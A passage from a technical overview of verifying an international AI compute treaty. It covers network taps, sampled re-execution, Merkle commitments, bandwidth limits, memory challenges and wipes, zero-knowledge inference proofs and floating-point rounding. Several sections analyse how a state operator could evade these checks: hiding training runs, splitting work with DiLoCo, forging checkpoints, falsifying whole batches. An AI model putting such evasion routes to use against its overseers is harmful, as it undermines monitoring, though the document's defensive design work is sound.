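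3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a secure area inside the data center.
4. The operator supplies the matching data and whatever is needed to repeat the job, including the model weights, the software versions and the batch size, meaning the number of inputs the model processed together.
5. At least three small groups of computers receive the same material. The operator trusts one group, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Each group checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests the work against the treaty's rules.
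6. If the groups agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. It may contain no more than the hashes the verifier asked about.

The secure area serves as a trusted cluster, although no single computer in it needs both sides' trust. It is air-gapped, with no connection to the outside except the controlled links. Each side can repeat large jobs on AI chips it doesn't trust. A simple device that side trusts gives the chip the inputs but not the operator's declared answer, so a sabotaged chip can't just return that answer.

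The operator commits to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so the verifier only needs to check a random sample. A few thousand checks that find no false records can rule out widespread falsification at a site of any size.

These checks confirm only the recorded work, so the verifier still needs compute accounting to rule out a hidden job. Cankaya's version, called resource accounting, would simulate how much memory and processor time the declared jobs needed and compare this with the tokens or training updates the site produced. It could be much more precise than assuming an MFU, because re-execution confirms details such as batch size that affect how fast a job runs. But the overview describes it in only a few lines and refers to unpublished work by others.

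Cankaya also argues that totals such as training FLOP are too coarse to catch covert AI development. This criticism is fair for the rules the overview covers, which include bans on particular uses of approved models. But the example rule limits total training FLOP, so its verifier needs much less detail.

### Faults that look like cheating

A check can fail at three points, and only the first counts directly against the operator:

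| What goes wrong | Possible reasons | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The data are missing or don't match the hash | The operator lost, altered or withheld them | The operator fails the check |
| The repeated job gives a different result | False details, a technical problem, or work other than what the operator declared | Investigation |
| The groups of computers disagree | A fault or sabotage in one of them | No verdict leaves, and an investigation starts |

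A mismatch can come from a violation or from an innocent cause. Cankaya's examples of innocent causes are a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory and checking software that misjudges an unusual case. If an operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, it has less reason to fear getting caught. But false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common. The parties would also agree on a staged investigation, with each stage requiring more disclosure, until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. The overview leaves open what those stages should be.

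Investigators can compare failed samples with the normal rate of chip failures. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from Meta's training of Llama 3 that a chip fails unexpectedly about once every 50,000 hours. The example site would have about five such failures a day, or some 430 in 90 days, so its operator could always cite real failures. But these could not account for a hidden run at the threshold, which would occupy about 3,200 of the 10,000 chips for the whole period. If the operator covered those hours with invented work, nearly a third of the samples would fail. The cause is harder to determine when only a few samples fail, as might happen with a small secret job.

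The operator also has reason to be suspicious of faults, because the verifier's computers could disagree with the others on purpose, and each deliberate fault could leak one bit of confidential information. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate.

### Traffic that never reaches a tap

A tap records only the traffic on its own cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives the example of taps on every link between racks, which would miss all the traffic inside each rack. Network taps also miss traffic between chips inside the same server. A single server hardly matters under the example rule, because its eight chips could do only about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak, or 1/400 of the threshold.

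Tapping only the edge of the site leaves a much larger gap, because an entire hidden run could take place inside the site. For chips that serve customers, Cankaya suggests tapping the links around each pod of a few hundred chips. A pod of 300 chips could do about 9 × 10^23 FLOP over the period, so a run at the threshold would need about 11 pods, and the traffic between them would have to cross the taps.

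This is much harder for declared training, where the chips exchange so much data that the tapped boundary might have to enclose the whole training cluster. The alternative is to sample the very fast links inside the cluster. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is studying whether passive splitters work reliably at those speeds.

### Slow links between pods

Instead of recording traffic between pods, the verifier could restrict it, as Scher and Thiergart proposed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculated how much room there is for such a limit, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In ordinary large-scale training, the copies of a model combine their updates after each step. With two bytes per parameter, one set of updates is 1.34 terabytes. If a copy sends and receives that much every ten seconds, it needs

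2 × 1.34 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second.

When the same model answers questions, only text has to enter and leave. For 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token, this comes to

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second.

Training needs nearly 200,000 times as much bandwidth. Suppose each pod at the example site holds one copy of a secret 200-billion-parameter model and can send only one megabyte per second. One exchange of updates would take 4.6 days, so the pods could complete about 19 in the 90 days. Without that limit, they would complete about 780,000 at ten seconds per step. A pod of 128 chips could still train on its own, but at 40% of peak throughput it would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

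Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Answering questions, generating images and generating video each stayed below one megabyte per second, with image generation reaching 0.7. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so honest operators would need some allowance for it.

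They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps before sharing its updates. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The model had only 8 billion parameters, but transferring that much data at one megabyte per second would still take more than a day. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the limit held, but they consider better methods of this kind the main threat to it. Their measurements came from software on the servers under test, so a treaty would need limits that the operator can't change. The example site's operator also couldn't accept slow links on the chips it uses for declared training.

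### Testing whether a chip has room to spare

The verifier can also test for spare capacity directly, by sending the chip a problem it can solve in time only if it uses most of its memory or processor. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried four such tests on Nvidia's H100 and on the T4, an older and much smaller chip. They assumed that neither the chip nor the server around it could be trusted.

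Three of the tests keep the processor busy. One is a hash puzzle that the chip can solve only by trial and error, one is a long calculation whose steps it must do in order, and one is a set of large matrix multiplications like those in AI work. When the researchers ran a language model on the same chip, the tests took longer, and larger models generally caused longer delays. These tests run continuously, so they increase power use and slow down legitimate work.

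In the fourth test, the verifier fills part of the chip's memory with a block of random data. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it sends a fresh random number, which the chip has to combine with data from many scattered places in the block. If the operator has moved the block into the server's ordinary memory to free up space, each access takes longer. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, the difference was more than 350 milliseconds over 550 measurements. When the researchers also loaded a language model of 72 billion parameters, the two didn't fit in the chip's memory together, so part of the block moved out and the answers became visibly slower.

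Monfared and colleagues did not set a formal threshold between an acceptable answer and a late one, and they leave the rates of false alarms and missed cheating to future work. They describe their results as statistical indications of use, not proof. The test also can't distinguish one H100 from another, so an operator might answer from an idle chip while the chip under test does something else.

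A block that fills only part of the memory also leaves room for a hidden run. If the example site's chips have 80 gigabytes each, like a common version of the H100, a 60-gigabyte block leaves 20 gigabytes free. Across 3,200 chips that is 64 terabytes, while the weights of a 200-billion-parameter model take up only 0.4 terabytes. The limited space might slow a hidden run but would not rule one out. Chips doing declared work need their memory for that work, so the tests are most useful for chips the operator says are idle, whose hours would otherwise remain in the residual. Testing all of those chips at the same moment would also prevent the operator from using one to pass another's test.

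Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to taps. In principle, a probe close to a server could use the response delay to detect whether the server fetched an answer from its own memory or from another server. Fetching from its own memory takes up to about 200 nanoseconds, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds from another server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can do this.

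### Wiping the memory

A verifier can erase whatever an operator is hiding in a machine's memory by filling all of that memory. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments on a server with H200 chips. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine expands it into enough numbers to fill its memory, each calculated from earlier ones. The verifier then asks for numbers from random locations and allows one millisecond for each reply. In that time, the server's main processor could carry out about 41,000 hash calculations, but recreating a missing number would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers correctly must therefore have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

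From these tests, Amodo estimates that wiping one server tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks, but could take more than 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disk included. The firm's one-terabyte test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after its fast section filled up and averaged only about 160 over the whole disk. Writing to several disks at once might help, though Amodo had not yet tried it.

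Wipes could limit hidden training even if the verifier never detected it. If the verifier wiped every machine every two weeks, the operator would lose any secret, partly trained model unless the operator had sent a copy out past the taps. In two weeks, the whole example site running at 40% of peak could do 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under half the treaty threshold. The wipes would take up about 7% of the site's time if each took 24 hours, or 0.2% if each took 43 minutes. A declared run could continue from a saved copy, which the operator would bring back in through the taps.

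The weak point is the memory a machine needs to carry out the wipe. Amodo thinks it can reduce this to less than one gigabyte. But if each of the example site's 1,250 servers kept even a third of a gigabyte, together they could hold a 200-billion-parameter model's 400 gigabytes of weights. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo doesn't yet know how to wipe it. The wipe must also happen on all the machines at the same time, or the operator could move the model between them.

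### How far the prototypes have come

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention a prototype tap by a group called Ulyssean and Amodo's prototype bandwidth limiter for individual server trays. Much of the remaining equipment doesn't exist. For instance, Cankaya expects a treaty to require that the traffic-cleaning part of the gateway be built as fixed circuitry, but nobody has done this yet.

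Amodo has published an assessment of 17 pieces of engineering that the approach needs. *Fides*, a software testbed for a tap that hashes packets, reports that the assessment rated only four as active and memory wipes as uncertain. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says Amodo ranked testing against deliberate attack among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid plans an 18-month project in which one team builds a monitoring system and another tries to break it.

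Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. These design goals leave out the burden on operators of changing how they work. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the forum LessWrong, objects that strict monitoring could force operators to give up the tools that make large-scale computing fast, which would give them a strong incentive to move both honest and forbidden work to chips outside the system.

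## Re-running samples of declared work

The verifier checks the operator's account of its work against taps and weight snapshots by repeating some of that work. Repeating all of it would require about as many chips as the operator has, so the verifier re-runs a random sample on the trusted cluster.

### Committing before the draw

As in the tap-based system, the operator must commit to every record before the verifier draws its sample. Otherwise the operator could prepare true records for the chosen jobs and invent the rest.

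If there are no taps to make the hashes, the operator can hash its own records, and it doesn't need to send a separate hash for each one. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash commits the operator to the whole set. If the verifier later asks for one record out of a billion, the operator supplies that record and about 30 hashes that connect it to the final hash, which shows that the record was in the set from the start.

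### Repeating an answer

A record of inference consists mainly of the model, the input and the output. The trusted cluster loads the model, checks that its weights match the declared hash, and gives it the input. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice affects all later ones, so a single early difference would make the rest of the answer impossible to compare. The cluster can avoid this by feeding in the declared answer and checking, at each position, whether the model would have chosen the next declared token. If the model chooses tokens partly at random, the operator also has to record the seed, or starting value, of its random-number generator.

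Matching words are fairly weak evidence, because a smaller model often chooses the same ones. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that the record also include a hash of one internal result, such as the numbers in the model's last layer at the last token of a long text. Those numbers depend on a great deal of earlier arithmetic, so the operator doesn't have to store all the intermediate results, which would be infeasible. The hash matches only if the repeat is bit-exact. Chips can round the same sum differently, so the cluster has to reproduce the original conditions, including the batch size. Otherwise, even a repeat of honestly declared work may differ in its last digits.

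### How many samples are enough

Suppose a share p of the records is false, and the verifier draws k of them independently. Each draw has a chance of 1 − p of hitting a true record. The chance that all k are true is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of drawing at least one false record is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, checking 3,200 samples has a probability of about 0.96 of detecting a false one. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the site, as long as its records greatly outnumber the samples.

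The example rule needs far fewer samples, because a run at the threshold occupies so much of the site. Suppose the operator runs secret work at 40% of peak and covers the chip time with false records. The formula then gives these sample sizes:

| Share of chip time under false records | Secret work in 90 days (FLOP) | Samples for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10^25 | 12 |
| 10% | 3.1 × 10^24 | 44 |
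| 1% | 3.1 × 10^23 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10^22 | 4,603 |

These numbers hold only if each record's chance of selection is proportional to its chip time. If every record had the same chance, the operator could put all its false hours into one very large record among a million small, accurate ones, and the verifier would almost never select it. The verifier can prevent this by dividing the declared work into pieces of equal chip time before sampling.

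The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If checks exposed only half of the false records sampled, the verifier would need about twice as many samples. If 0.1% of records are false, the verifier should expect about three mismatches in 3,200 samples, but an honest operator whose equipment corrupted 0.1% of its records would produce just as many.

### When false records fill whole batches

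Chips usually process many requests together, and Cankaya's 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64. The paper counts them as 3,200 independently verifiable sequences. But if the operator falsifies whole batches, the 64 sequences in each batch are either all true or all false, and looking at the other 63 adds nothing. The verifier has really made only 50 independent draws:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 0.05.

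The chance of detection falls from 96% to about 5%. This drop is calculated from the paper's formula and sample sizes; the paper does not report it. This case is also more realistic for hidden computing, because the requests in a batch share the same chip time. An operator who wants that time for a secret job would have to skip the batch and invent records for all of it.

The verifier can restore the 96% by taking one sequence from each of 3,200 different batches. Repeating every batch in full would multiply the trusted cluster's work by 64, but this may not be necessary. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of sequences in a batch often affected the result for the first sequence, but the words in the other sequences never did. A verifier that imitates the chip in software should therefore be able to calculate one sequence alone if it knows the batch size.

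False records can also cluster in time or place. An operator might do all its secret work on a few racks during one week, and a verifier that sampled thousands of records from only three days would probably miss it. The verifier has to sample from the records of all the chips over the whole period.

### What the repeats cost

To estimate how much computation checking inference would take, Cankaya used traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. In late 2025 OpenRouter handled about 2 trillion tokens a day, and the average request was about 6,000 tokens, nine-tenths of them in the prompt. Re-running 3,200 such requests would mean processing 19 million tokens, or about one hundred-thousandth of a day's traffic.

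Re-running the sample takes 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, at two operations per weight. One of the example site's chips could do this in about 11 hours at 10% of peak. Re-running 3,200 whole batches would raise the share to about 0.06% of the day's traffic. In Cankaya's most pessimistic case, with 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens each, the share is 0.16%.

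The verifier may want to avoid AI chips, since it might not trust their maker. Based on raw arithmetic speed, about 275 ordinary server processors could keep up with the largest workload, and 3 could keep up with the smaller one. Cankaya would multiply both numbers by at least ten to allow for the extra work of reproducing an AI chip's rounding, which gives about 2,750 and 30. The paper's main text gives a figure of tens to hundreds of processors, which fits the smaller workload but not the largest. Even 2,750 processors would be a modest expense for a treaty between major powers.

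### Replaying a stretch of training

A training run is too long to repeat in full, but the verifier can repeat short pieces of it. The idea comes from proof-of-learning, which Shavit's transcript check builds on. Researchers devised proof-of-learning so that a developer could show it had trained a model, for instance if someone else claimed to own the model. The developer keeps a similar transcript that includes saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains the model on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

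Under a treaty, the operator would commit to all of this as it went along. Cankaya's system overview includes such a rule among terms that governments might agree on. Under it, developers would file commitments to every checkpoint and to the training data between checkpoints with an independent body, without revealing either. Comparing hashes takes little compute, so the verifier could check throughout the chain that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with. If chips also took Shavit's snapshots, the chain would have to pass through the weights they recorded.

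Replay could expose the padded declaration described earlier. The operator of the example site trains a 200-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens but declares 25 trillion, so 40% of the declared training never happened. If the operator can't forge checkpoints for the missing part, each segment the verifier draws has a 40% chance of being false, and drawing nine gives about a 99% chance of finding at least one false segment.

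The time needed to re-run a segment depends on its length. If each training step reads 15 million tokens and the operator saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, one segment takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A trusted cluster of 100 chips running at 40% of peak would need more than five days to re-run one segment and 47 days to re-run all nine. With a checkpoint every ten steps, all nine segments would take about 11 hours.

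But frequent checkpoints take up a lot of storage. To resume training, the operator needs the weights and the running averages that guide the next adjustments. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of this model is 2.8 terabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps over the declared run takes about 4.7 petabytes, and saving one every ten steps takes about 470 petabytes.

A compromise would be to hash the model every ten steps but store it only every 1,000. When the verifier picked a ten-step piece, the operator would recreate its starting point from the nearest earlier copy. This works only if rerunning the training reproduces the model bit for bit, because a single different bit would change the hash. Cankaya's experiments covered inference only, and according to the paper, training makes more use of operations whose results vary from one run to the next. Deterministic replacements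 exist, and leading developers already prefer them, but a treaty would have to require them.

The trusted cluster also has a minimum size. Holding one 2.8-terabyte checkpoint in memory takes 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before any calculation starts.

### Forged training records

Later researchers showed that forged checkpoints could pass early versions of proof-of-learning even though nobody had done the training they described. Any tolerance for rounding differences helps a forger, because a forged checkpoint only has to come close to the right answer.

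A forger in an ownership dispute wants credit for someone else's model, whereas an operator under the treaty would fake a training run to explain chip time it spent on something else. Faking the run is only useful to the operator if it takes much less computing than actually doing the training.

One crude way for an operator to avoid the computing would be to declare 1,000 steps that each change the model's weights by zero. The weights would end as they started, so the operator would know the result without running anything, and re-running the steps would confirm it. Inspectors would spot zero-change steps at once, but an operator could look for subtler data and code with the same effect. Baker and colleagues list testing for such code and data as an unsolved research problem in verification. Requiring a hash of every step's internal results would make this harder, since the operator would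 normally have to run a step to know them.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Re-execution requires the operator to load its most valuable secrets onto a machine that the other side helped to build. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a file that lets a checker confirm that a calculation followed certain rules, without revealing the calculation's secret numbers. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each model output, it expresses the calculation as a huge set of equations that hold only if every step is correct, and commits to the values in them. The operator then responds to random challenges about combinations of those values. One wrong value would almost certainly make the responses inconsistent, while added random numbers hide the weights.

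Until recently this took far too long for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the company's measurements:

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
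|---|---|
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparing the commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving software | About 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

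According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the last comparison is with the time that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, takes to process prompts. Models write text more slowly than they read it, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that produces long answers. FlashProve is still much faster than earlier systems. One of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its average rate, FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds.

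Proving all the work would still be infeasible. If half the example site's chips served customers, the operator would need roughly 360,000 more chips to prove all their work at 72 times the original compute. The verifier can instead ask for proofs of a random sample, as it would with re-execution. Proofs for 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 a little over eight hours and fill 60 gigabytes. One 24-thread processor could check them in about 15 hours.

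FlashProve can't yet do this for ordinary traffic. Its limit of 1,024 tokens is about a sixth of the length of the average OpenRouter request. It also proves inference on an integer-only version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that on two sets of test text, the integer model's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. These differences add up over a whole answer, and Ticong notes that none of 192 stored replies from floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An operator would therefore have to serve its customers with the integer version, or nearly every honest answer would fail a strict check.

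By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one that follows the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Solberg's own system, Sable, checks all the tokens, including random choices made from an agreed seed, and handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens. On models of about 30 billion parameters, its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. But they are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's secret weights. A treaty verifier that demanded 3,200 proofs a day would reach that number within a week.

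Operators would have other worries about FlashProve. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. The team wrote formal proofs of the protocol's security but, according to Help Net Security, doesn't promise that the code people run matches those proofs exactly.

Some researchers give up part of the guarantee to save time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies sampling inside a single calculation. The operator commits to the intermediate values in a Merkle tree and reveals only those along randomly chosen paths. On a small image model and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, this reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds, although a sample can miss a false step that a full proof would expose. The protocol in *Privacy-Preserving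 Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also lacks the full guarantees of a zero-knowledge proof, but it ran about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method of the time on one pass through the same Llama model.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that proofs of inference could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would suit a rule that companies may serve only approved models, but they are less useful for the example rule, which concerns training. A valid proof shows that a committed model gives a certain answer, but the operator could have produced the proof later and on other chips, so it is weak evidence of what a particular chip was doing at the time.

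### Records that the operator never made

Sampling tests only the records that the operator submits, so it cannot detect a run that the operator leaves out. Suppose the example site's operator uses 3,200 chips for a secret run and submits no records for them. Every submitted record is then true, so p is zero and the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any sample size. The verifier could repeat every declared job, or demand a proof of each one, and find nothing wrong.

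Only the compute accounts would show the gap of 6.9 million unexplained chip-hours. If the operator fills that gap with invented records, about a dozen samples will probably expose them. If it leaves the gap open, it has to hope that the verifier blames slow software. A smaller secret job may require neither invented records nor an unexplained gap. In the earlier example, the operator secretly raised its utilization from 40% to 50%, and the accounts balanced while 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP went unrecorded. Every sample from that site could pass too, unless the re-runs also revealed how fast the operator's software really ran.

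## How rounding errors identify hardware and software

An honest re-run can fail to match the original because computers round. They store most numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, and each addition loses any digits that don't fit. The resulting error depends on the order of the additions, which varies between chips and between programs. This variation makes exact checks harder, but it also leaves traces in the result of the chip and software that produced it.

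### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a counterexample in a 16-bit number format that is common in AI. Take a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. At that size the format can hold only multiples of 32, so the computer rounds the sum back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. Floating-point addition is thus non-associative: the grouping can change the answer.

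A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates, in layer after layer, so small rounding differences spread. They can show up in the output when the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that at about 1% of positions in 2.6 million tokens of model output, the leading token was at most 11% more likely than the runner-up. Moving a 16-bit model to a different type of GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work) typically changed the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by about 6%.

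Rounding differences between GPU types can often change a model's text, even when the model always chooses the likeliest token. Cooper and colleagues tested three models this way on sets of mathematics and science problems, using A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Depending on the model and the problem set, the text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31–100% of the problems.

### Where a GPU's rounding differences come from

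Most of the computation in a large model is matrix multiplication. Nvidia's GPUs do this in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. The circuit fixes the order of addition, but Nvidia doesn't publish the details. Badash and colleagues worked them out by testing. In one test they entered 1 and −1, which cancel, with a very small third number, and reduced the third number until it vanished from the answer. On Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, it still appeared at 2^−24 but vanished at 2^−25.

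An Ampere tensor core adds the running total and eight products in one step, then adds the next eight products to the result. A Hopper tensor core, as in the H100, adds the running total and all 16 products at once and keeps one more binary digit. The same inputs can therefore give slightly different results on the two chips, though each chip gives the same result every time.

A large matrix has to be split into many blocks, and the way they are combined depends on the kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation. Nvidia's libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication and select one based on the chip, the library version and the shape of the matrix. Batch size is part of that shape, so a request processed alone may use a different kernel from the same request in a batch of eight.

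On a busy server, the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the result can look random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token.

True randomness comes from atomic additions, in which many parts of the chip add their partial sums to the same place in memory, each as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions depends on small delays that differ from run to run. Cankaya found this in only a few kernels for models with compressed integer weights. One 8-billion-parameter model gave varying results with one of these kernels and identical results with another.

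| Source of the difference | Same result if nothing in the set-up changes? | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition inside tensor cores | Yes | Chip design |
| Approximate exponentials and square roots | Yes | Chip design, mathematical library |
| Choice of kernel | Usually | Chip, software version, matrix shape, batch size |
| Atomic additions | No | Timing during the run |

The choice of kernel is usually but not always repeatable, because some software times several versions and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated this timing on the same GPU, the software picked a different version for one of nine matrix shapes. An operator can avoid this by saving the choice.

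Researchers have handled these differences by accepting small mismatches, forcing every chip to add in the same order, recording how the original run rounded, or reproducing its rounding exactly.

### Accepting small mismatches

Karvonen and colleagues designed a test that does not require the operator's and verifier's answers to match exactly. A language model commonly picks a token by adding random numbers to the candidates' scores and taking the highest total. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, and more than 98% of their tokens agree. Where they disagree, the verifier calculates how far the declared token's total falls below that of the verifier's own choice. Rounding usually causes small gaps between near-tied tokens, while a different model or setting causes more and larger gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises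 an alarm if the average is too high.

The experiments used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each set-up. The honest runs used A100 and H200 chips in several arrangements, and each dishonest run changed one thing. With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, the test identified models with weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

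The test became weaker when the verifier had to accept honest results from different chips. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it could no longer reliably detect a small increase in how randomly the model chose its tokens. Giving more weight to rare large gaps fixed this. Deciding which set-ups count as honest is harder. Karvonen and colleagues excluded one honest set-up with different inference software from their main results for this model, because its rounding differences were about as large as the effect of the 8-bit memory. If a treaty allowed that software, its verifier would also have to tolerate the 8-bit memory.

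Another version of the test compares compressed copies of the model's internal results. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, because internal results differ even where the tokens agree. However, the operator has to save the copies while the model runs, and the copies don't show whether the operator chose the tokens honestly.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a model. Anyone who repeats the calculation and finds a difference outside the tolerance can challenge the result. The two sides then divide the calculation into pieces, find the first piece they disagree about, and divide that again until a single operation remains. A formula for the worst possible rounding error can settle some disputes. For the rest, a committee repeats the operation and votes, using tighter limits based on differences measured on real chips.

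They measured those limits for four models, including Qwen3-8B and an image generator, on four GPU types. For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case formula. They then tried to change a model's final output through many small errors, each within tolerance. None of these attacks succeeded against the measured limits, and no honestly computed result failed the check. Against the worst-case formula alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. The system added about 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time.

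A state hiding a training run has a different aim from these attackers. It doesn't need to change any declared answer, and may only want to run a faster kernel than it declared and use the time saved for the hidden run. The vote also requires an honest majority, which two rival governments can't provide by themselves.

### Forcing one order

Engineers can instead write kernels that always add in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab did this so that batch size no longer affects the result on a given type of chip. Its kernels slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%, according to Cooper and colleagues. If the whole example site slowed by that much, its operator would lose the equivalent of 2,000 chips. Newer kernels may cause less slowdown. Cankaya cites a 2026 technical report in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its batch-invariant kernels.

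Cooper and colleagues extended the idea to different types of chip. Their system, ReproFuse, avoids tensor cores and uses basic instructions that follow a published standard and round identically on every GPU. Its large matrix multiplications gave bit-identical results on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases. When they ran three models on four sets of problems, answers differed between GPUs for only one problem, with one model. The difference arose in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, because it still used ordinary kernels.

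ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, the best earlier method, but LayerCast is itself slower than ordinary inference. Giving up tensor cores sacrifices a lot of speed, since Badash and colleagues put them at ten or more times the speed of the basic circuits for some calculations. The slowdown would probably be greatest in training, which depends heavily on arithmetic speed.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because a computer adds whole numbers exactly, as long as the total fits in the available bits. But the operator then has to serve a slightly different model, as with FlashProve.

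If a fixed order makes every chip and batch size give the same bits, the verifier can check the answer more easily but can no longer tell from it which chip or batch size was used.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

Rounding differences affect training more than inference because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the differences build up. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method that lets two parties with different GPUs train identical models. Both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the intermediate results to 32 bits, which removes most of the digits that differ.

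Rounding alone doesn't always make the trainer's and auditor's results match, because two nearly equal numbers can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if both round to whole numbers, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

But copying every decision would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both would round to 3 on their own, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 2. The trainer therefore records nothing when its result is very close to the rounded value.

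With this method, Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training exactly across three older Nvidia GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. An earlier proof-of-learning method would have needed over 140 times as much storage to achieve a low but nonzero error rate.

The 200-billion-parameter model in the running example is about 1,700 times the size of that GPT-2. AI chips are also slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so few developers would accept this method for a large run. Later researchers have tried to reproduce the rounding without asking the operator to change how it computes.

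### Imitating the tensor core

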